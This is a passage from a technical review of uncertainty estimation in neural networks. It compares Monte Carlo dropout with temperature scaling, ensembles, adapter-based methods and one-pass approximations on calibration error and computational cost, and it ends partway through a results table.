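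### Fine-tuning on easy science questions

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause overconfidence too. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions (ARC-Easy) and tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), another science set (SciQ) and questions about everyday matters (CommonsenseQA). They had noticed that in several models, expected calibration error was lowest early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, uses the early model as a reference.

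1. Fine-tune the model as usual and keep a frozen copy from an early point, chosen on validation data.
2. For each answer class, average the frozen copy's internal features over the training examples, giving more weight to examples whose true answer it considered likely. The similarity of an example's features to each average yields a second set of probabilities.
3. Train with cross-entropy plus two penalties, one for departing from the frozen copy's predictions and one for departing from the probabilities in step 2.

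The first penalty stops confidence from rising towards 100%. If the frozen copy gave the true answer a probability q and the penalty has weight α, the sum of cross-entropy and the weighted penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of (1 + αq) / (1 + α). For q = 0.7 and α = 0.2, this probability is 0.95.

Xie and colleagues compared EUA-Cal with ordinary fine-tuning and ten other methods. The two strongest alternatives were versions of evidential learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. The table gives ECEs.

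| Method | ARC-Easy (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.254 |
| Evidential learning | 0.026 | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.184 |
| Evidential learning with information bottleneck | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.161 |
| EUA-Cal | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly the same on SciQ as on ARC-Easy (92% and 93%), and so was ECE. Calibration failed on the two sets where accuracy dropped, to 80% on ARC-Challenge and 72% on CommonsenseQA. EUA-Cal halved ECE on both sets but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about 2 points. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA was still almost twice that of the ordinarily fine-tuned model on familiar questions.

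Xie and colleagues did not compare EUA-Cal with MC dropout, deep ensembles or temperature scaling, so their results do not show whether it is better calibrated than a dropout network. They mention MC dropout and deep ensembles only as methods that require running inference several times.

### When the evidence is missing

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, January 2026) removed some of the evidence for answering its test questions, whereas the questions in the October study still contained everything needed to answer them. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from 15 to 18 frames of each video and then from six.

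This differs from covariate shift because the input no longer determines the answer. Two videos with different answers can share the same six frames. If half the videos containing those frames have answer A and half answer B, no model can justify confidence above 0.5. Under covariate shift, a better model could recognise the changed input and rightly remain confident.

Ortiz measured both stated confidence and token probability, in separate runs. The table gives the results for token probability.

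| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.047 |
| 6, across the whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.063 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.088 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.085 |

Mean stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804 when the model saw six frames from the whole video, and the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, because removing two thirds of the frames changed confidence by less than 6%. But the share of frames removed is a poor measure of how much useful evidence the model lost. The small rise in errors suggests that most of the questions did not need the extra frames, so a large fall in confidence would have been wrong.

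A threshold on stated confidence also still worked. At a threshold of 0.71, the system answered 54% of the questions instead of 64%, and in both cases about 9% of its answers were wrong. In one of Ortiz's examples, a question about how a brown dog holds down a white one, the model was right with a confidence of 1.00 on the full set of frames and wrong with a confidence of 0.70, just below the threshold, on six frames. The half-video tests are better evidence of a fault, since accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points while confidence hardly changed.

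### Large models without dropout

Ortiz did not test MC dropout, which requires access to a model's internal layers. Many recent models were also trained without dropout, which the method depends on. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) explains that developers of large language models do not use dropout because they usually train on each text only once, which causes little overfitting. In the paper's tests on models of up to 1.4 billion weights, training without dropout gave better results on language modelling, grammar, question answering and inference. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) also describes dropout as often disabled in current models such as Qwen2.5.

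A language model trained without dropout gives identical outputs on repeated passes unless an engineer turns dropout on. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) does this by setting the rate to 0.1 in the attention layers, then measures the mutual information for each token and restores the original settings. Turning dropout on makes the outputs vary, but the variation may not reflect what the model failed to learn. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation relies on dropout during training, so it does not cover such a model.

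For this reason, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, consider MC dropout infeasible for many popular language models. They add small random noise to the model's internal signals instead.

### Dropout on adapters

Fine-tuning only an adapter introduces dropout training with less compute. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank of 8 gives about 4.5 million trainable weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Dropout on the adapter varies only this correction, so the resulting spread in predictions leaves out any uncertainty about the frozen weights.

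*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested MC dropout on adapters for Llama-2-7B, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested it on adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. Both fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. In the table, the small shift is to the two ARC sets, and the large shift is to other subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health for Llama-2, and college chemistry and physics for Llama-3.1. The figures are average ECEs.

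| Method | Llama-2, familiar | Llama-2, small shift | Llama-2, large shift | Llama-3.1, familiar | Llama-3.1, small shift | Llama-3.1, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.098 | 0.190 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.126 | 0.354 |
| MC dropout | 0.088 | 0.185 | 0.350 | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.320 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.182 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | – | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.229 |
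| Laplace approximation | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.138 |
| The paper's own method | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.152 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

(The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the trained adapter weights.)

Under the large shift, MC dropout reduced ECE by only 1% for Llama-2 and 10% for Llama-3.1. Temperature scaling, which needs a single forward pass, roughly halved ECE for Llama-2. Dropout also helped less than temperature scaling when a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was tested on mathematics problems. Dropout lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.119, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.107. Both papers propose a method that competes with MC dropout. Lin and colleagues also used the same fixed training settings for every method, so a carefully tuned dropout rate might do better.

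Random masks are not necessarily the problem, since Zhang and colleagues' own method also switches parts of the adapter off at random and averages ten passes. However, it masks whole components of the correction BA and learns from the data how often to switch each one off. When they switched off a fixed number of components at random, calibration was worse and the best number depended on the task. This supports learning the dropout rate, as Concrete Dropout does.

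### Varying the words or the network

MC dropout varies the network itself by applying random masks, whereas sampling several answers from a fixed network varies only the choice of words. If decoding always selects the most likely token, any differences between MC dropout's answers come from the masks alone.

The spread among sampled answers and the spread across dropout passes can disagree completely. A good model predicting a fair coin toss gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 under every dropout mask, so sampled answers will differ but the probabilities won't vary across dropout passes. Now suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 without dropout, but gives "Sydney" that same probability under half the masks. Ten answers sampled without dropout will probably all be "Canberra", while ten dropout passes will show the disagreement between masks.

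Most recent evidence favours measuring agreement among sampled answers, at least for detecting errors. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming. The two best methods overall measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

Varying the network as well as the sampled words can improve the detection of wrong answers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer each of 1,319 school arithmetic problems ten times, and used the entropy of its final answers to detect wrong ones. Adding small random noise to the later layers during sampling raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 without reducing accuracy. The entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from sampling alone, so the two gave partly different information. The study used additive noise rather than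 dropout, and did not test the method under distribution shift.

### The cost in tokens

The next table gives figures for a question of 100 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens, and ten samples or passes. P(True) and stated confidence also need a follow-up question, which is taken to be 20 tokens long. Reading a token usually takes less time than generating one, because the model can read a whole text in parallel but must generate tokens one after another.

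| Procedure | Tokens generated | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with its token probabilities | 200 | 100 |
| One answer with P(True) | 200 | 120 |
| One answer with a stated percentage | about 202 | 120 |
| Ten sampled answers | 2,000 | 100 |
| One answer, then ten dropout passes over it | 200 | 3,100 |
| Ten answers, each with its own dropout mask | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Answers sampled without dropout can all rest on the same interpretation of the question because the network is the same each time. A new dropout mask changes the network's internal activations, so the model has to process the question again. Running ten dropout passes over a finished answer generates no extra tokens, but it only shows how the probabilities of the words in that answer vary. Testing whether another mask would lead to a different answer requires generating a new answer with that mask.

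A single pass gives the exact probability a model assigns to each letter in a multiple-choice question, so sampling answers is wasteful. Ten samples would only estimate that probability, with a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is 0.7. Ten dropout passes do add information, but the model has to process the question ten times. Small adapters do not avoid this extra computation, since the frozen weights also have to run on every pass. Lin and colleagues estimate that inference with four dropout passes takes about four times as much computation as with ordinary LoRA.

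## Measurements of what repeated passes cost

Training a network for MC dropout takes about as much computation as training an ordinary network, so nearly all the extra computation happens during prediction. Ovadia and colleagues give formulas for the compute each method they tested requires. In the table, m is the compute for one full pass through the network and d is the compute for its last layer alone.

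| Method | Computation per prediction | Networks to store | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | m | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | m | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | m + (T − 1)d | 1 | 1 |
| Full MC dropout | Tm | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of T networks | Tm | T | T |

Temperature scaling also needs one pass over the held-out examples to fit τ, which adds 0.5% to the total computation with 5,000 held-out examples and a million later predictions. The formulas omit the computation needed to draw the random masks. The masks don't need to be stored, because a computer can regenerate them from the seed of its random number generator.

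Suppose a model takes 20 ms per pass, including 0.1 ms for the last layer, and has to process 30 camera frames a second. It then has 33.3 ms for each frame.

| Passes | Time per frame, full MC dropout | Frames per second on one processor | Time per frame, last-layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 20.0 ms |
| 5 | 100 ms | 10 | 20.4 ms |
| 50 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 24.9 ms |

The processor can handle only one frame in three when it runs five full passes one after another, and only one in thirty when it runs 50. With last-layer dropout, it can process every frame from the camera even at 50 passes, but last-layer dropout did little to improve calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

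### Latency, throughput, energy and memory

Latency is the time between an input and its result, and throughput is the number of inputs a system handles per second. Extra hardware can restore throughput without restoring latency. In the camera example with five passes, three processors taking frames in turn can handle all 30 frames a second, but each result still arrives 100 ms after its frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, compared with 0.3 metres in 20 ms. Five processors that each run one pass on every frame would bring the latency back to about 20 ms. For 50 passes, taking frames in turn needs 30 processors, and running one pass per processor needs 50.

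Latency matters most when high uncertainty has to trigger an immediate response. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a supervisor component that rejects predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and starts a fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the street. A hospital that analyses scans overnight can wait much longer for each result and needs only enough throughput to finish by morning.

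Energy use depends mainly on the total amount of computation. If the camera's processor draws 30 watts while running, one pass uses 0.6 joules, five use 3 and 50 use 30. At 30 frames a second, the average power is 18, 90 and 900 watts respectively, however many processors share the passes. The real increase may be somewhat smaller if a processor runs several passes together, because it can fetch each weight from memory once for all of them.

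MC dropout needs more memory when the passes run together than when they run one after another. If they run together, the program has to hold the intermediate outputs of every pass at once. If they run one after another, it only has to keep running totals of the probabilities, their squares and the entropies between passes, which are enough to calculate the mean, variance and mutual information. With 100 MB of weights and 40 MB of intermediate outputs per pass, 50 passes need about 140 MB one after another and 2.1 GB together. The weights of an ensemble of 50 such networks take up 5 GB.

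### The claim of constant running time

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that the passes can run concurrently, so the running time stays the same as that of standard dropout. In a companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), they explain that an engineer can fill a batch with T copies of the same input and send it to a graphics processor (GPU), which applies a different mask to each copy. They acknowledge there that test time otherwise grows in proportion to T, but argue that this should not be a real concern because convolutional networks often run on distributed hardware.

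This argument depends on having idle hardware. A GPU that processes one small image at a time may use only a fraction of its capacity, so a few extra copies take little extra time. But if a service keeps its GPUs fully occupied with users' images, ten passes per image would cut the number of images it can handle to about a tenth. In both cases, T passes require T times the arithmetic of one pass. Weiss and Tonella call MC dropout the fastest approximation to a Bayesian network, but they rate its prediction effort as high and its training effort as minimal.

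*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) reports how much time batching can save on small devices. Klein ran LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on two ARM processors for embedded systems. The network had ten output layers, which added less than 3% to its arithmetic. Each batch contained different images, but an equal number of copies of one image would need the same amount of arithmetic.

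| Images in the batch | Time on Cortex-A72 | Time on Cortex-A76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 ms | 0.27 ms |
| 8 | 0.91 ms | 0.41 ms |
| 16 | 1.32 ms | 0.46 ms |
| 32 | 2.71 ms | 0.63 ms |
| 128 | 8.00 ms | 2.93 ms |

Eight images took 1.8 times as long as one on the older A72 and 1.5 times as long on the A76. If dropout passes scale in the same way, eight of them would take less than twice as long as one on an otherwise idle device. The saving mostly disappears on a busy device. If the device already processes 16 images at a time, eight passes for each image mean a batch of 128, which takes about six times as long as a batch of 16 on either processor. Drawing the dropout masks would add some time that these measurements do not include.

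### Sharing passes among GPUs

The other way to run passes concurrently is to use more processors. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) divided random samples of a network among up to 16 GPUs. They increased the number of samples in proportion to the number of GPUs and measured efficiency, the time on one GPU divided by the time on several. An efficiency of 100% means that the running time stayed constant as they added GPUs and samples.

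Efficiency stayed close to 100% for a Bayesian vision transformer on CIFAR-10. For a weather model with more than 200 million parameters, it was above 90% on up to four GPUs and 80% on eight. At 80% efficiency, eight GPUs take 1.25 times as long to produce eight times as many samples as one GPU, so total GPU time rises tenfold.

The third network was the only one that used MC dropout, and its efficiency fell sharply beyond four GPUs. It had two hidden layers of 128 units and predicted Germany's electricity consumption. Özdemir and colleagues explain that each pass took so little computation that communication between the GPUs took up much of the time. The loss of efficiency therefore seems to come from the network's small size rather than from dropout itself.

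These measurements are for training, when the GPUs have to combine their gradients for every weight after each step. To make a prediction, they only have to combine their outputs, so test-time passes should scale better. Standard dropout training uses only one mask per example and doesn't need this kind of sharing.

Limited memory can make it necessary to split the samples across GPUs during training. Each 40 GB GPU could fit only two samples of the weather model, even with one weather map per batch, so training with 16 samples required eight GPUs. Training needs this much memory because the GPU has to keep the intermediate outputs to calculate the gradients. A single GPU could run all 16 passes one after another at test time, when it can discard those outputs.

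### Measured running times

Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) compared the computation required by several methods in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*. With five passes, MC dropout takes as much computation to train as a single network and five times as much to run. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much as a single network both to train and to run, but it had a lower ECE than MC dropout on all four of their image segmentation datasets. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which estimates uncertainty from a network's internal features, needs only one training run and one pass.

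Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also propose a method that switches each unit at random between two activation functions, such as ReLU and a smoother alternative. Like MC dropout, this method needs repeated passes. They timed it on CIFAR-10 with one H100 GPU.

| Passes | Time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 s | 93.81% | 0.223 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 7.06 s | 94.26% | 0.186 | 0.013 |
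| 5 | 11.06 s | 94.68% | 0.162 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 20.99 s | 94.37% | 0.176 | 0.007 |

Running time grew almost linearly with the number of passes, even on a powerful GPU, at about 2.0 seconds per pass plus a fixed 1.1 seconds. Five passes took 3.6 times as long as one, and ten took 6.7 times as long. The fixed time may come from work done only once, such as loading the images. The table does not include MC dropout, but it would probably scale similarly, since it also makes one random choice per unit.

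On the embedded processors, Klein compared a single LeNet-5 with an ensemble of ten, using batches of 128 images.

| Processor and software | Single network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A72, before tuning | 59.43 ms | 594.31 ms |
| Cortex-A72, after tuning | 8.17 ms | 81.69 ms |
| Cortex-A76, before tuning | 26.50 ms | 265.04 ms |
| Cortex-A76, after tuning | 2.55 ms | 25.49 ms |

Ten full dropout passes would need about the same arithmetic as the ten networks. Every ensemble time is ten times the single network's, apart from rounding, so Klein may have calculated these times instead of measuring them. In tuning, a compiler searches for the fastest way to run each operation on a particular processor. Tuning made the networks seven to ten times faster, and on the A76 ten tuned networks took slightly less time than one untuned network. An engineer who finds ten passes too slow should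 therefore first check whether a single pass is running efficiently.

Choosing the settings can also add to training time. In experiments on small tabular datasets, Gal and Ghahramani searched automatically for the noise level that their formula for predictive variance requires. On the Naval dataset, the whole procedure took 276 seconds on average, about two thirds of which went to the search. Training with the chosen settings took 95 seconds.

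### How many passes are enough

If the outputs of different passes for one input have a standard deviation of s, the average of T independent passes has a standard error of s/√T. For s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.063 with 10 passes and 0.020 with 100, so ten times the computation reduces it by about two thirds. Reaching a standard error of ε takes (s/ε)² passes. For ε = 0.02, that is about 6 passes if s is 0.05, 100 if s is 0.2, and 625 if s is 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for a probability.

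Sampling error matters most near a decision threshold. Suppose a system refers an answer to a person whenever its confidence is below 0.80, and unlimited passes would give an input a confidence of 0.84. If s is 0.2, the system would wrongly refer this input about 26% of the time with ten passes and about 2% with 100.

Estimating the spread itself takes more passes than these figures suggest. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(T − 1)), or 35% with 5 passes, 24% with 10 and 7% with 100. The variance formulas of Gal and Ghahramani, Grefsrud and colleagues and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also divide by T instead of T − 1, so they underestimate the variance by an average of 20% with 5 passes and 1% with 100. An engineer who chooses a variance threshold using 100 passes should therefore not apply it unchanged to a system that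 uses 5.

Fewer passes are enough to improve an average score over a whole test set. The expected Brier score after T passes is its value with unlimited passes plus V/T, where V is the variance of the predicted probabilities across passes, summed over the classes. Averaging T passes therefore gives 1 − 1/T of the improvement that unlimited passes would give over a single random pass, or 80% for 5 passes, 90% for 10, 95% for 20 and 99% for 100.

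This fits the results of Ovadia and colleagues on blurred CIFAR-10 images, where additional passes improved MC dropout's Brier score with diminishing returns beyond five. More passes made little difference to last-layer dropout, possibly because its passes differ little from one another. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues' results also levelled off early. Their NLL rose between five and ten passes, probably because of chance or some other difference between the runs, since averaging over more passes should lower the expected NLL.

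Small gains in accuracy can take more passes to establish. In 2015, Gal and Ghahramani tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that had an error rate of 7.95% with standard dropout, which predicts in one pass with all units switched on. With MC dropout, the improvement exceeded one standard deviation after 20 passes, and the error rate settled at 7.71% within 100. At 100 passes, the network made 24 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images but used 100 times the computation. Two other networks made 16 and 5 fewer mistakes per 10,000, and the method brought no improvement on ImageNet.

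The repeated passes helped much more in a version of LeNet with dropout after every layer, including the convolutional ones. This network performed very badly when evaluated with standard dropout, but when Gal and Ghahramani averaged 50 passes through the same trained network, it had the lowest error of all those compared. For a network like this, the passes are necessary for a good prediction as well as for an uncertainty estimate.

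Recommended numbers of passes differ partly because the passes serve different purposes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth uncertainty bands for the carbon dioxide data, but considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. Ovadia and colleagues used 300 passes for handwritten digits and only five for newsgroup messages. Five to ten passes give most of the improvement in an average score, but a reliable decision about one doubtful input may need 100 or more.

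Some applications need no extra passes. In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained a simulated agent to collect rewards and avoid penalties. For each action, the agent ran the network once with a random mask and chose the option that scored highest. The random masks made it try different actions, and it reached a given level of reward after 25 training batches, compared with 175 for a standard method. Many image systems already average predictions over several crops of one picture. In their 2015 paper, Gal and Ghahramani suggested using a different mask for each crop, although the spread of the predictions would then also include differences between the crops.

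### Passes compared with ensemble members

The number of passes also determines whether MC dropout takes less computation than an ensemble. With five passes and five networks, the two need the same computation per prediction, but dropout needs only one training run instead of five. In the main comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, however, MC dropout used 128 passes per image and the ensemble used ten networks, so dropout needed almost 13 times as much computation per prediction.

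By a rough calculation, the ensemble takes less total computation than MC dropout after about 1.8 million predictions. Each CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs, or complete runs through the training data, on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, with the other 10,000 held out. If a training step on one image takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, training one network is equivalent to 24 million passes, and training the nine additional networks is equivalent to 216 million. The ensemble needs 118 fewer passes per prediction, so it makes up for those 216 million after about 1.8 million predictions. If MC dropout used only five passes, it would always take less computation than the ten networks.

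### Errors that more passes leave in place

More passes reduce sampling error but not the method's bias. The expected squared error is b² + s²/T, where T is the number of passes, s is the standard deviation of the confidence across passes, and b is the difference between the correct confidence and the value that unlimited passes would give. Suppose MC dropout converges to a confidence of 0.85 on inputs where only 60% of the answers are right, and s is 0.2. The root-mean-square error is then 0.258 with 10 passes and 0.251 with 100, and further passes cannot bring it below 0.25.

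The spread across passes can be small even when the bias is large. Grefsrud and colleagues ran 200 passes on inputs far from the training data and found a spread close to zero, so the estimated sampling error was also close to zero. Thousands more passes would not have changed this result, because the network made almost the same prediction under every dropout mask.

Sampling error also cannot explain the poor calibration that Ovadia and colleagues measured on the harder image corruptions. With 128 passes and s = 0.2, the standard error for one image is only 0.018, and most of this noise averages out over a test set of 10,000 images. In the WILDS evaluation, Seligmann and colleagues used only ten passes and found almost no benefit from MC dropout on photographs from new camera sites. More passes would probably not have helped much, because ten already give 90% of the improvement in Brier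 score available from averaging.

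## Cheaper substitutes for full Monte Carlo dropout

Several methods avoid running the whole network T times for every input. Some keep dropout but reuse computation between passes or between video frames. Others calculate the spread of the predictions in a single pass, or replace dropout with a different source of uncertainty.

### Storing the activations before dropout

Every pass on the same input computes the same values up to the first active dropout layer. A program can therefore run the earlier layers once, store their output, and repeat only the rest of the network. This gives exactly the same predictions as full passes with the same masks.

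The layers before the first dropout layer give the same output on every pass, so they need to run only once per input. Ma and Kaewell (2020) timed this in *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, using an 18-layer network with dropout only before its final layer. The layers before dropout took about 25 times as long as the part after it. At that ratio, ten passes take about 35% longer than one. The saving shrinks as dropout moves earlier. If half the computation comes after the first dropout layer, ten passes take as much computation as 5.5 full ones.

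If a network also has earlier dropout layers, Ma and Kaewell switch them off at test time. The shortcut is then no longer exact, because it leaves out the variation their masks would have caused. Ma and Kaewell used the method to recognize signals from 44 known radio transmitters and reject signals from four unknown ones, but did not measure calibration.

Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to an object detector in *Stochastic-YOLO*. They put dropout before each of the last two convolutional layers in the detector's three output branches, and ran ten passes with little more computation than a single pass. They also averaged matching boxes across passes before removing duplicates, which avoids the clustering step that merged neighbouring objects in Beemelmanns and colleagues' driving study.

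Azevedo and colleagues tested the detector on 14 kinds of image corruption at five levels, and argue that dropout improves its uncertainty estimates, especially for box positions. Their metric, probability-based detection quality, combines the probability given to the correct class with the quality of the predicted position, but does not measure calibration. The comparison also favours dropout, since they gave the ordinary detector's box corners a variance of zero.

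#### Why late dropout varies less

Applying dropout only before the final layer leaves the computed features unchanged and varies only which of them the final layer uses. With many features, most of that variation averages out. Suppose 512 features in a two-class network contribute equally to a logit lead of 5 for one class. With a dropout rate of 0.5, and the remaining features doubled to compensate, the lead has a standard deviation of 5/√512 = 0.22 across masks. About 95% of passes then give a confidence between 0.990 and 0.996. Features that contribute unequally, or that favour different classes, would produce more variation.

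Dropout in earlier layers changes the features, and later layers can amplify the change. Dropout only in late layers leaves the features unchanged, so it cannot be used to detect that they are misleading. This may be why last-layer dropout improved calibration so little on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

#### Late dropout against plain softmax on text

In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) asked whether late dropout is worth even its reduced computation. They trained convolutional networks on five text datasets, stored the activations before the final dropout layer, and ran 50 passes from there with a dropout rate of 0.5.

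On unaltered text, dropout helped little. With features from the language model BERT, the ECEs of the two methods differed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The table shows how well each score identified doubtful answers among the newsgroup messages. F1 combines precision and recall and is averaged here over 20 topics. Vote entropy is the entropy of the classes predicted in the 50 passes.

| Score | F1, all messages | F1 without the least certain 20% | F1 without the least certain 40% |
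|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.974 |
| Average of 50 passes | 0.859 | 0.923 | 0.949 |
| Vote entropy of 50 passes | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.970 |

Plain softmax gave the best ranking here, and the dropout passes took 12 to 272 times as long as its single pass. On three datasets the ratio was above 50, which is more than 50 complete passes should need, so software overhead probably explains part of the difference. Calculating the vote entropy took even longer than the dropout passes, with 12 seconds for the newsgroup messages and 216 seconds for a set of film reviews.

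The result changed when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT features of the newsgroup messages. Softmax became highly overconfident, while the dropout average's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy. They show this in diagrams but give no ECE, and they tested only one dataset with artificial noise. They also did not apply temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the gap with almost no extra computation.

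Holm and colleagues recommend softmax where accuracy is high and computation is limited, but warn that it may be unreliable where accuracy is low. Distribution shift can make an accurate model inaccurate, so good results on familiar text are not enough to justify dropping the extra forward passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

### One pass per video frame

A video system can spread its dropout passes over successive frames. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos*, 2018) ran a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, once per frame with a new dropout mask each time, and pooled the outputs of recent frames. If neither the camera nor the scene moves, averaging the outputs from N frames is equivalent to averaging N passes over one frame.

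In a real video, the method assumes that the scene changes slowly enough to match each object with its position in the previous frame. Huang and colleagues estimate the movement of each pixel, shift the previous average accordingly, and add the new output:

P_t = α O_t + (1 − α) × shifted P_(t−1)

Here O_t is the output for frame t, P_t is the running average, and α is the weight of the new frame. After many frames of a still scene, the average has the same sampling error as (2 − α)/α equally weighted passes, which is nine passes for α = 0.2.

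If the shifted image does not match the new frame at some pixel, the movement estimate is probably wrong there, so the method gives the new output more weight. With α = 0.7, for example, the average is equivalent to only 1.9 passes. Fast-moving objects and objects that have just come into view therefore benefit little from the averaging.

On road videos, Huang and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up over five-pass MC dropout, while the overlap between predicted and true regions falls by less than 2%. Replacing five passes with one reduces the network's arithmetic only fivefold, so something else must explain the rest of the speed-up.

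*Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposed a simpler version without the correction for movement. This version measures how often the outputs of the last few frames disagree about the class at each pixel. A window of three frames needs three passes in total, compared with nine for ordinary MC dropout with three passes per frame.

Movement between frames also causes disagreement, which adds to the measured uncertainty. On driving videos at 30 frames a second, a window of three frames gave an average uncertainty of 0.033, while three ordinary passes gave 0.022 or 0.032 (the paper prints both figures). A window of nine frames gave 0.065, against 0.035 for nine ordinary passes. At the lowest frame rate tested, the nine-frame window gave 0.118. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.7 metres between the first and ninth frames at 30 frames a second. A fixed warning threshold could therefore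 respond to the car's speed as well as to unfamiliar surroundings.

Vogt and colleagues tested dropout under natural shifts by training networks on daytime or clear-weather images and evaluating them on images taken at night, at dawn, in rain and in snow. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.66 to 0.77, similar to the 0.68 and 0.74 on familiar images. But these tests used five ordinary passes per image, because the labelled images mostly do not form sequences. The tests also measured only whether uncertainty rose with error, not whether confidence matched accuracy.

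The dropout layers were inserted after training, so the Bayesian derivation does not apply to these networks. The error rate stayed at about 0.21 for dropout rates up to 0.4, so a single pass with dropout can supply both the segmentation and the uncertainty.

### Carrying a mean and a variance through the layers

Another approach replaces random sampling with a calculation. Each unit has a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and each layer computes new means and variances from those it receives. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (Qendro, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) extended this technique to convolutional networks trained with dropout.

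Consider a linear layer whose inputs have means μ_i and variances σ_i². Dropout removes each input with probability p, and the rest keep their original size. For an output with weights w_i and bias b,

mean = b + (1 − p) Σ w_i μ_i

variance = Σ w_i² [(1 − p)(μ_i² + σ_i²) − (1 − p)² μ_i²]

Suppose two inputs are fixed at 2 and 1, with weights of 1 and −1, no bias, and a dropout rate of 0.5. The output has a mean of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Both values are exact, since the four equally likely masks give outputs of 1, 2, −1 and 0, which have the same mean and variance.

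The output then passes through a ReLU. The method treats it as Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, which gives

mean after ReLU = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

mean square after ReLU = (m² + s²) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. In the example, m is 0.5 and s is 1.118, so the mean becomes 0.74 and the variance 0.66. The true outputs after the ReLU are 1, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.69. The approximation is close even though four separate values look nothing like a Gaussian.

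A more serious error can come from treating all the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two units pass on the same randomly dropped value, which has a variance of 1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true variance is 0, and if it adds them, the true variance is 4. The method gives 2 in both cases. Errors like this can build up over many layers and make the estimated spread too large or too small.

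Qendro and colleagues sample logits from the Gaussian at the last layer, apply the softmax to each sample and average the results. This adds little time because the network runs only once.

They tested five-layer networks on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson TX2 and Jetson Nano. Two of the three tasks were to recognize a person's activity from motion sensors, and the third was to recognize spoken commands. The table gives accuracies.

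| Task | Plain network | MC dropout, 30 passes | Ensemble of ten | One-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, phones and watches | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| Activity, body sensors | 83.9% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
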